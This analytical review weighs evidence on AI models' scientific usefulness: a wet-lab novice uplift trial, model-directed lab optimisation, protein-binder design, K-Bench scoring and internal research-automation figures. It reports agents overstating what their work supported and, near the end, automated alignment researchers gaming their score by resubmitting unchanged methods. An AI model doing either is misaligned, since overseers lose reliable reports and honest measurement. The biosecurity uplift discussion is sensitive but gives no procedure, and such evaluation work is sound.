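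*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains that so few people finished because they had to succeed at several tasks, and the probabilities of success multiply. If success at each task were independent of the others, the share completing all three would be 0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 = 2.0% with models and 0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 = 1.2% without. That is one or two people in the first group and one in the second.

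The actual numbers were higher because the successes were linked. Some people are more careful or persistent than others and do well at everything. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so everyone who produced the virus had passed two of the three core tasks. The primary endpoint therefore depended on how many of them also completed the cloning. The rates in the table correspond to 14 virus producers with models and nine without. Four of the 14 completed the cloning, as did five of the nine. The group with models was ahead on virus production and behind on the primary endpoint because of a few people.

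### What the trial could have detected

The power of a trial is the probability of detecting a statistically significant difference if there is a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given a power of 90% with about 75 people per group. The tasks were much harder than the researchers expected.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. The chance would have been 73% if the models had tripled the odds, for a success rate of about 17%.

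Five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the model group. The model group would have needed about 13 successes for a significant result. A trial would need roughly 440 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. That is almost six times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean that the models made no difference. The trial does give fairly good evidence against the very large effect that many experts had expected.

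### A 1.4-fold improvement, perhaps

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis that combined all five tasks. It started with a broad range of plausible effects and used the data to narrow that range. The result for each task informed the estimates for the others, and the analysis allowed for differences in skill between participants.

For a typical task of this kind, access to models multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed without models, the best guess is that 28% would succeed with them, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. The estimated probability that models helped at all is 85.5%.

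The 1.42 figure is an average and can't apply to every task, since it would imply a 111% success rate for pipetting. Five tasks are also a small sample for a claim about a typical task.

Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these results are far from independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In cell culture, people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hong and colleagues tested only whether models helped, not whether they harmed, and did not adjust for testing several tasks. Leaving out people who dropped out also partly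 undoes the randomisation.

### Written tests from the same period

Models had looked far more useful on a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025, has 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. Some questions include images, so the test isn't text-only, but it doesn't involve handling samples. Experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

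Those scores are for models working alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based biology tasks with and without models, many of which were also used in the laboratory trial. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. A low score without models is unsurprising, because each question requires picking out every correct statement on a list. With five statements, someone guessing would be right one time in 32.

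Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" across all the tasks. This figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high.

For comparison, odds ratios calculated from the success rates in the laboratory trial range from 0.8 for cloning to 1.8 for cell culture. The 95% interval for cell culture is roughly 0.9 to 3.5, which excludes 4.16. The trial's small size is therefore probably not the only reason models seemed to help less in the laboratory.

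The computer study also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. A few participants found questions from two of the eight benchmarks online.

Models also didn't help on every benchmark. On a long virology design task, novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave participants the key scientific paper, which left little to look up, though they also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right, models help novices most when the hard part is finding information. That could also explain some of the laboratory result, since the internet group there had search engines, textbooks and videos. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

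### Hands, bad advice or poor questions

The results for individual tasks don't fit very well with the obvious explanation for the contrast, that written skill doesn't transfer to the bench because so much there depends on tacit skill. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn sterile technique and how healthy cells look from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without models, and it is the task with the clearest sign that models helped.

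In cloning, by contrast, the models failed at the written part of the work. Much of the difficulty lay in analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right fragments and reagents, which can be done entirely in text, but the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

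SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' chats, and their findings support this explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

The written tests may therefore have overstated even the models' written skill. Some less favourable results were already available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test with 108 questions about protocols that contain a serious error. The model has to say how to fix the procedure, without multiple-choice options. Every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 PhD scientists. The best model was o3, which had beaten nearly all the virologists on the other test.

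Novices may also have used the models badly. An expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, but a novice may trust the answer and order the wrong reagent. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% and the novices with models scored 25%. In the laboratory trial, some participants hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image, although this count leaves out images sent to Claude.

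It is less clear that better use of the models would have changed the laboratory results. Participants who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But heavy users aren't necessarily skilled users, and people who are stuck may ask more questions. The interval around this estimate is also wide enough to include a substantial benefit. A better test would give a third group of novices several weeks of training with the models, or have experienced biologists do the same tasks.

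Bad advice is the best-supported explanation for the cloning result. For the other tasks, the trial can't separate the effects of bad advice, poor questions and poor lab technique. The primary endpoint had too few successes to be sure that there is anything to explain.

### Old models and a missing repeat

Hong and colleagues measured how much models help people with little or no laboratory experience. They did not test whether a model could direct research, and the participants never had to decide what was worth investigating. Their result is also weak evidence of how much models would help trained technicians, who could carry out good advice and would notice some bad advice.

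The models used in the trial are now more than a year old. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in the final weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the kinds of questions participants asked, including which DNA fragments to use. This result, too, is about written answers, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial to see whether novices now do better in the laboratory.

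*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions that Parry, Williams and colleagues collected from 77 forecasters and specialists before the trial's results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would succeed without models and 27% with them. The virologists in the group were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After learning the real figures, respondents expected 7% of novices with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

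If these forecasts are about right, a repeat of the same size would probably find nothing significant either. A trial would need about 700 people per group to reliably tell 11% from 6.6%. The original trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so a trial that large may never happen. It would be cheaper to give novices more time, or to make the number of steps they complete the primary endpoint, because far more people would then contribute to the result.

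## Laboratory experiments chosen by AI models

In the trial with novices, people did the bench work and the models only gave advice. Other teams have had a model choose the experiments and, in some projects, sent it the results so that it could choose the next ones. Sending results gives the model experimental feedback, which a written exam with one reply per question leaves out. Most of these teams were trying to improve a product or method rather than evaluate the model, so their projects often lack the comparisons needed to test the model.

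### A cheaper recipe for making protein

Biologists usually make a protein by growing bacteria that produce it. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the bacteria open and use the contents, called lysate, in a tube. They add salts, a source of energy, building blocks and DNA that encodes the protein. The ingredients affect each other, so nobody can work out the best recipe without testing different mixtures.

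OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 search for a cheaper recipe. The goal was the lowest cost per gram of a fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. GPT-5 designs a plate of 384 tiny wells, with 78 recipes in four wells each and the rest for controls and standards.
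2. A program checks that the design is complete and that the machines can carry it out.
3. Ginkgo's robots mix the ingredients, keep the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and measure the glow.
4. GPT-5 receives the results, writes notes on them and designs more plates.

People prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote the robots' protocols.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues, cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams, so its protein cost $698 per gram. GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, so a litre cost about $1,283. A litre of GPT-5's mixture was therefore 23% cheaper than a litre of the published one and produced 27% more protein.

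### What changed in each round

| Round | Recipes tested | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results | Starting point, with noisy measurements |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 | Lower cost, similar amount of protein |
| 2 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had requested | Lower cost, more protein |
| 3 | 3,211 | Better lysate, new DNA, internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data and Olsen's paper | Large improvement in both |
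| 4 | 4,244 | Results from round 3, with much the same set-up | Lower cost, more protein |
| 5 | 7,809 | A rubric for selecting GPT-5's designs | Similar cost, much more protein |

Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 recipes, although their figures for the six rounds add up to 28,008.

In its notes on round 0, GPT-5 criticised the spread between wells that held the same recipe, which was more than 40% of the average. In response, Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that had formed solids. The typical spread fell to 17%. With four wells per recipe, that reduces the standard error on the difference between two similar recipes from about 28% to 12%. Before the change, GPT-5 could easily have mistaken a recipe that scored well by chance for a good one.

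Experiments also showed which of GPT-5's plausible ideas worked. Before it had access to Olsen's paper, which relies on some of the same substances, GPT-5 noticed that the ready-made building blocks of RNA were expensive and suggested cheaper precursors. Replacing part of the building blocks with even simpler chemicals worked for only two of RNA's four letters. GPT-5's top suggestion for a new ingredient was polyphosphate with an enzyme that uses it to recharge the building blocks. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 requested were not for sale, and a related phosphate had no benefit.

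Rounds 1 and 4 provide the clearest evidence that feedback helped, because people changed little else before them. The jump in round 3 was larger, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the results, the paper, the better lysate or the new tools. To isolate the effect of feedback, the team could have had a second copy of GPT-5 design each round with the same tools and ingredients but without the earlier results.

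In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores. This is a reason to doubt that a model judge could replace the experiment, though Smith and colleagues don't consider it conclusive.

The team also reports that only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error and filled every well with nothing but two sugars. The error rate of under 1% reflects both GPT-5 and the checking program, because the team generated twice as many designs as it needed, expecting some to fail the check.

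### Where the 40% saving came from

GPT-5 may not be responsible for the whole saving. In Olsen's recipe, lysate and DNA account for more than 90% of the cost. The new recipes contain 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 units of DNA instead of 8.7. Smith and colleagues describe the lower amounts as standard in their reactions, so people rather than GPT-5 probably chose them.

The cost of the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. Multiplying by the yields gives a drop from $144 to about $79 per litre, a saving of $65. The total cost per litre fell by $393, so about $328 of the saving, or 83%, came from using less lysate and DNA.

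The higher yield is better evidence of GPT-5's contribution. At Olsen's yield, protein from the cheaper litre would have cost about $535 per gram, and the higher yield reduced this to $422. Less lysate would normally produce less protein. But Ginkgo had also improved its lysate and DNA, and the yield for the older recipe comes from Olsen's paper, not from a new run at Ginkgo. Running both recipes with the same lysate and DNA would show how much better GPT-5's mixture is. Running a conventional optimisation program with the same number of wells would show whether the search needed a language model.

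The team also used one of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, but only six reached amounts visible on a gel.

### An additive for a difficult reaction

OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 more freedom in a project with Molecule.one, a company with a robotic chemistry laboratory. According to OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), the goal was to improve one of several important types of reaction. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the few highest-ranked ones and picked four to test.

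One proposal concerned Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds, which are common in medicines. The reaction gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a family of molecules important in drug discovery. GPT-5.4 identified this weakness itself and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, turned the plan into detailed instructions and ran the experiments. Chemists made small corrections. The largest was to avoid a solvent that might react with the stronger oxidants. TEMPO worked best of the ten oxidants tested. The system then proposed a narrower second cycle, which showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked almost as well.

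The two cycles took 10,080 reactions, which would take a chemist running three every working day about 13 years. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. The typical yield is still low, but a chemist who only needs enough of a molecule to test it may now get that much.

Small-scale measurements can be misleading, and choosing the best of ten additives tends to exaggerate how much it helps. Chemists therefore repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials. TEMPO raised the yield for 11 pairs and more than doubled it for eight. If the additive had no effect, 11 or more improvements out of 14 would occur only about 3% of the time. This is reasonably strong evidence of a real effect, although no independent laboratory had reproduced it when OpenAI published the result.

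The overall quality of GPT-5.4's ideas is harder to judge. Of the four proposals that chemists selected, three held up in the laboratory and one failed. Nobody tested the thousands of other proposals or used the same robots to test four of the chemists' own ideas for comparison.

In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, one of the participants, calls the objective highly open-ended. This fits the early part of the project, when GPT-5.4 had to find a problem worth solving. But chemists made the final choice of proposals, and from then on the system had a well-defined goal, which was to increase the yield. The experimental feedback came only in this later stage.

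### Seventeen scorpion-toxin binders out of 211

In October 2026, Anthropic reported a project to design small proteins, called binders, that attach to scorpion toxins. The project had only one round of experiments. Citrini Research, an investment research firm that took part, presented the result as an antidote, a claim that specialists dispute in Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un* (2026).

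An unreleased version of Claude worked for 64 hours and produced 318,484 designs against five toxins. It used 12 protein-design tools and about 10,000 GPU hours, according to TGRT Haber's *Akrep zehrine karşı yapay zeka protein yaptı! Panzehir için umut veren çalışma*. After an opening prompt and four further instructions, it chose 180 designs for testing, and the researchers added 31 with its help. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. To pass, a design had to bind strongly enough, give consistent results in both laboratories and show no detectable binding to an unrelated human protein.

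Seventeen of the 211 designs made passed, or 8.1% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 13%). The pass rate should not be calculated from all 318,484 designs, because nobody made the others and some of them might bind.

The 8.1% pass rate also combines two tasks of very different difficulty. Of the 60 designs meant for a single toxin, 11 passed (18%). The other 151 were meant to bind several toxins, and six (4%) passed for one toxin and none for more than one. If all 211 had been single-toxin designs with the same success rate, about 39 would have passed instead of 17.

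Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives 10–15% as a typical hit rate in protein design and reports nearly 50% for Claude Mythos 5.1 across 12 other targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that an earlier campaign found binders for 14 of 15 targets. These figures are not a good basis for judging the scorpion project, because some proteins are much easier to bind than others. Adaptyv Bio, which tested the designs in the earlier campaign, found that hit rates varied widely between targets. The pass criteria may also differ.

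Judging the 8.1% hit rate would require testing other designs for the same toxins in the same laboratories under the same criteria. An expert could produce one set with the same design tools and computing time. Another set could be a random sample of Claude's 318,484 designs, to show whether Claude's selection helped. The comparison would need about 325 designs per set to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a hit rate of 8% from one of 15%.

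Adaptyv Bio's design competitions allow some comparison between the earlier campaign and human designers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that 40% of Claude's designs bound to a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7% of human entrants' designs. But pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that Claude had access to the contest entries for four of the six competitions. The original entrants didn't have that advantage.

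Binding to a toxin is also not enough to make a protein an antidote. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, akrep zehrine karşı 318 bin protein tasarladı* notes that the laboratories used manufactured toxins instead of real venom. The two strongest binders attach near the binding site of an antibody known to protect mice, which is encouraging, but nobody has tested whether they block the toxin in cells or animals. Infobae reports that Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, a specialist at the Technical University of Denmark, considers finding a binder relatively easy and turning it into a medicine the hard part.

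Claude had no opportunity to design a new batch in response to these results. The project therefore tests how well Claude can design and select proteins, but not how well it learns from an experiment. Researchers could test that by giving one copy of Claude all 211 results and another copy none, then having both design a second batch.

### Real results with the wrong interpretation

An older experiment at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, shows that a real experiment can leave the main claim in doubt. The lab's software chose recipes for inorganic materials that earlier calculations had predicted, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The system did not rely on a general-purpose model like GPT-5. In 2023, the team reported in Nature that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

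A-Lab's software identified the products from X-ray patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions placed each element at its own positions in the crystal. In many of the real samples, different elements probably shared the same positions at random, which would make those samples known materials. The two arrangements can produce patterns that differ only in a few weak peaks.

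A-Lab's team defended its work but conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better. The robots had made powders and the instruments had recorded real peaks, but researchers disagreed about what the powders were.

The Ginkgo project has less of this problem because the glow directly measures the amount of a known protein, but GPT-5's explanations of the results are less certain than the measurements. In round 5, recipes with an additive called spermidine produced a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising the molecules that make protein. But GPT-5 also chose which recipes got spermidine, and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible and in need of further experiments. They could test this one by running the same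 recipes with and without spermidine.

In September 2026, a dispute arose over whether Claude deserved credit for a discovery. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If that is right, the result may be weak evidence that Claude could have found the enzymes without the group's work, even if the enzymes are real. A full record of what Claude received, or a new attempt without the group's findings, would help settle the matter. Smith and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they recorded which ingredients GPT-5 had suggested before it received Olsen's paper.

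### The goals people had set

The three recent design projects gave the models different amounts of freedom, but each had a number to improve and limits on what the model could try:

| Project | Number to improve | Main choices left to the model | Main choices made by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein recipe | Cost per gram | Amounts of the available ingredients | The protein, the method and the ingredients to buy |
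| Chemical reaction | Yield | The weakness to fix, the additive and the follow-up experiments | The types of reaction and the four proposals to test |
| Scorpion toxins | Designs that bind | The proteins and most of the selection | The toxins and the pass criteria |

This makes feedback unusually easy to use. If one recipe costs $500 per gram and the next costs $450, the cheaper one is better, and the model doesn't have to judge whether the project is worthwhile. In the open research questions that Kirgis and colleagues set, the agent went wrong when it had to decide what a failed experiment meant for the whole project. GPT-5 never had to decide whether to stop lowering the cost of this protein and study something else.

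Companies also choose which projects to publicise, so these successes don't show how often such projects succeed. OpenAI cautions that its chemistry result doesn't show that AI can run a research programme from end to end. Zhu and Cai similarly conclude that robotic laboratories have worked within limits but have not proved reliable without supervision. There is good evidence, especially from the Ginkgo and Molecule.one projects, that models can use real results to improve a well-defined outcome, but much less evidence that they can use results to choose a better question.

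### A standard test with real experiments

AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE) is an attempt to build a benchmark from real experiments. The company 律动造物 developed it with universities including Berkeley and the National University of Singapore. A November 2026 news report by 机器之心, *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了*, describes it as the first public benchmark of its kind. Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built A-Lab, is among the participants.

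In AISLE, a model proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the model uses the result to decide what to do next. The model can first try experiments in a simulation of the equipment, which the developers correct with real measurements. The first round consisted of 4,079 real experiments at two sites. GPT-5.5 scored highest among the models that completed the laboratory ranking, with 41.19 out of 100. On tasks that required a model to improve a result while obeying safety limits, no model achieved a full pass.

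One of the tasks is to find a substance's pKa, the acidity at which half of its molecules have given up a hydrogen ion. The share that has done so is

f = 1 / (1 + 10^(pKa − pH)).

A model can estimate f from the light the solution absorbs, but the choice of pH determines how much it learns. f changes by about 0.58 per unit of pH near the pKa, but by only 0.023 per unit two units away. If each measurement of f has an error of 0.02, a measurement near the pKa gives the pKa to within about 0.035 units, while one made two units below it is off by almost 0.9. A sensible model would start with a few widely spaced measurements and then concentrate on the region where f changes fastest.

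The model has to choose informative experiments, as with the failed reaction that has four possible causes, but here real instruments supply the results. The task is still well defined because the pKa is a single number that the testers can measure themselves. AISLE therefore addresses the lack of laboratory feedback in written tests much more than the lack of open questions. The score of 41 would be easier to interpret alongside scores for a trained chemist and an ordinary optimisation program using the same equipment.

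Such tests are rare partly because they are slow to build and run. AISLE's developers needed nine months to get the sites working together. The first round ran for 46,626 minutes, or about 11 minutes per experiment, on tasks the developers had chosen for their quick and cheap feedback. FrontierScience collects 3,800 written answers per model, and even at that speed, running as many experiments would take about 30 days of continuous operation.

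Biology experiments are usually slower. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that making and testing 1,260 designs took just under three weeks. That is fast for so many proteins, but an agent that needed ten rounds of feedback would wait about 30 weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents automated laboratories as the solution to slow iteration, but the work it describes took six months. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by the time it published the results for GPT-5.

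In a test like the Ginkgo project, a new batch of lysate could also favour one model over another. Testers can avoid this by putting recipes from both models on the same plate, with the same lysate. But then they have to test the models at the same time, and pay to run the old model again when a new one comes out.

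## Reports from AI used in working research

People who design a test or demonstration of AI usually choose a goal that suits its purpose. Scientists who use AI in their daily work ask it for whatever they need that day. Records of this use show how models perform on requests that weren't written as tests, but someone still has to judge the results.

### Real requests and three model judges

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from 200 user sessions drawn at random from the logs of K-Dense Web, their company's agent for scientific work. They kept the first message of each session and any attached files. Many of these requests specify the goal only partly, and they typically have no reference answer. After removing 22 sessions that at least one model refused, the team ran nine models on the other 178 in August 2026, for a total of 1,602 runs.

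Three language models scored each run from 0 to 10 after opening the files the run produced. A score of 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04.

The judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.955. With m judges and n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

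where S measures how far apart the models' total ranks are. The formula uses only ranks. If one judge gives three models 9, 8 and 7 and another gives them 6, 5 and 4, W is exactly 1, although the first judge would accept two models' work and the second would accept none. K-Bench's judges had a milder version of this disagreement:

| Judge | Average for all runs | Average for GPT-5.6 Sol | Average for Claude Opus 5 | Models averaging 8 or more |
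|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 7.90 | 6.40 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 8.01 | 8.15 | Two |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.38 | 8.20 | 8.29 | Two |

W would also stay high if the same fluent mistakes misled all three judges. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that no human scored any run, so nobody knows how close a scientist's score would be to the judges' 8. Ratings of a few dozen results by the scientists who sent the requests would help settle this.

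First place is also uncertain, because Claude would have come first without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores as a judge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own runs slightly lower than the other two judges did, but it scored Claude's almost two points lower.

All nine models scored lower on scientific accuracy (6.22 on average) than on communication (7.33), which fits the view that models write better than they do science. But the judges disagreed more about the level of accuracy than about anything else they marked, and a 6 for accuracy may not be as bad as a 6 for communication. The judges also found that the agent had claimed more than its work supported in 31.4% of their assessments, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

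All nine models did worse on the longest quarter of the requests than on the shortest quarter, where the median request was only 96 bytes, or perhaps 15 words. If openness were the main obstacle, the models should have done worse on the short requests, which leave nearly everything to the model. But short requests may be for easier jobs, and they give the judges fewer requirements to check.

The models had only one attempt at each request, whereas a scientist using the product can answer a model's questions and correct its mistakes. The models also worked without K-Dense's scientific databases and tools. The scores may therefore understate how useful the models are in a real session.

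### Successes chosen by scientists

Case reports have the human expert judges that K-Bench lacks, but not its random sample of requests. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, describes cases in which the model contributed new steps to ongoing research in fields from mathematics to biology. The cases include four new mathematical results that the human authors carefully checked. The paper also documents the conversations with the model, which helps readers see who contributed what.

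One verified new result refutes the claim that a model can never contribute anything new, but it doesn't show how often a model does. A collection of 12 successes could come from 15 attempts or from 300, and a reader couldn't tell which. Half of the 14 authors worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in good examples. GPT-5 is now old, but the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 raise the same difficulty.

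The cases also come from experts working on their own projects, who can spot bad advice more easily than the novices in the laboratory trial. Case reports therefore show what a good scientist can get out of a model on a project the scientist chose before the model contributed anything.

### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies also use models in their own research, and two of them have published figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which could set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). The two goals therefore differ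 largely in whether the work is well-defined or open-ended.

OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of its researchers' sessions with coding agents. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A rough calculation for longer tasks assumes that half of successful six-hour tasks need no intervention, and that interventions are independent and equally likely at any time. A task of three eight-hour days is four times as long, so only about 6% (0.5⁴) of such tasks would finish without help. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because its definition of an intern includes human direction. An intervention may also be a single sentence, and newer models may need fewer.

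OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This was reasonable, but it probably excluded much of the open-ended work, because it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether an analysis answered the right question. The success rates may therefore apply mainly to well-defined tasks.

Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because choosing an experiment can take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue is more informative. The company also expects overall progress to be slower than its figures on agent use might suggest.

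### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, whose researchers divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each one, from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the top three levels:

- *Level 3, "collaborates".* AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
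- *Level 4, "leads".* Given a general prompt, AI can do most of the task itself, under a person's supervision.
- *Level 5, fully autonomous.* AI can identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a human.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

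Anthropic's model thus rated its own contribution, and K-Bench's results suggest that a model may overrate its own work. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise since February. Anthropic could check the levels by having the employees who did the work rate a random sample of the tasks.

Even if the ratings are accurate, "leads" describes who carried out a task, not who decided it was worth doing, since a person still writes the prompt at level 4. The zero at level 5 is more relevant to open-ended research, but it doesn't measure ability alone. If a company required human approval before deployment for safety reasons, no work could reach level 5, however capable the model was.

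### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic has also tested AI researchers against human ideas. The experiment concerns alignment failures, such as a model deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours:

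1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method.
2. Another copy of Claude checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
3. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

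(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A method that raises a benchmark from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore gets 0.5. The final score is the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method gets zero overall if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved. A method that clearly damages the model's general abilities is disqualified.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

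The human researchers, however, never saw a result and could not revise their proposals. This was a severe handicap because a method that greatly improved three benchmarks but slightly worsened a fourth would score zero. An agent would see the problem and fix it in the next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

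The agents also had far more attempts than people did. Their best method came from about 150, while people had submitted about four proposals per failure. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was, compared with about 1 for the best of four. This can't explain the whole gain, because the agents' top methods also beat the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, although that check doesn't compare the agents with people.

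For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would score only each agent's first proposal, or let people see their results and try again.

The team also started 30 new runs from a human proposal and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups performed about equally well. This is more useful evidence on whether agents need human direction, because the set-up was otherwise the same. For problems like these, experienced researchers' ideas seem to add little to what agents can find in the literature and by trial and error. But people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks for both groups. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that if a failure is new and has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

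An agent that is scored may also try to raise its score without improving its method. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 submissions. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

### How much the human part matters

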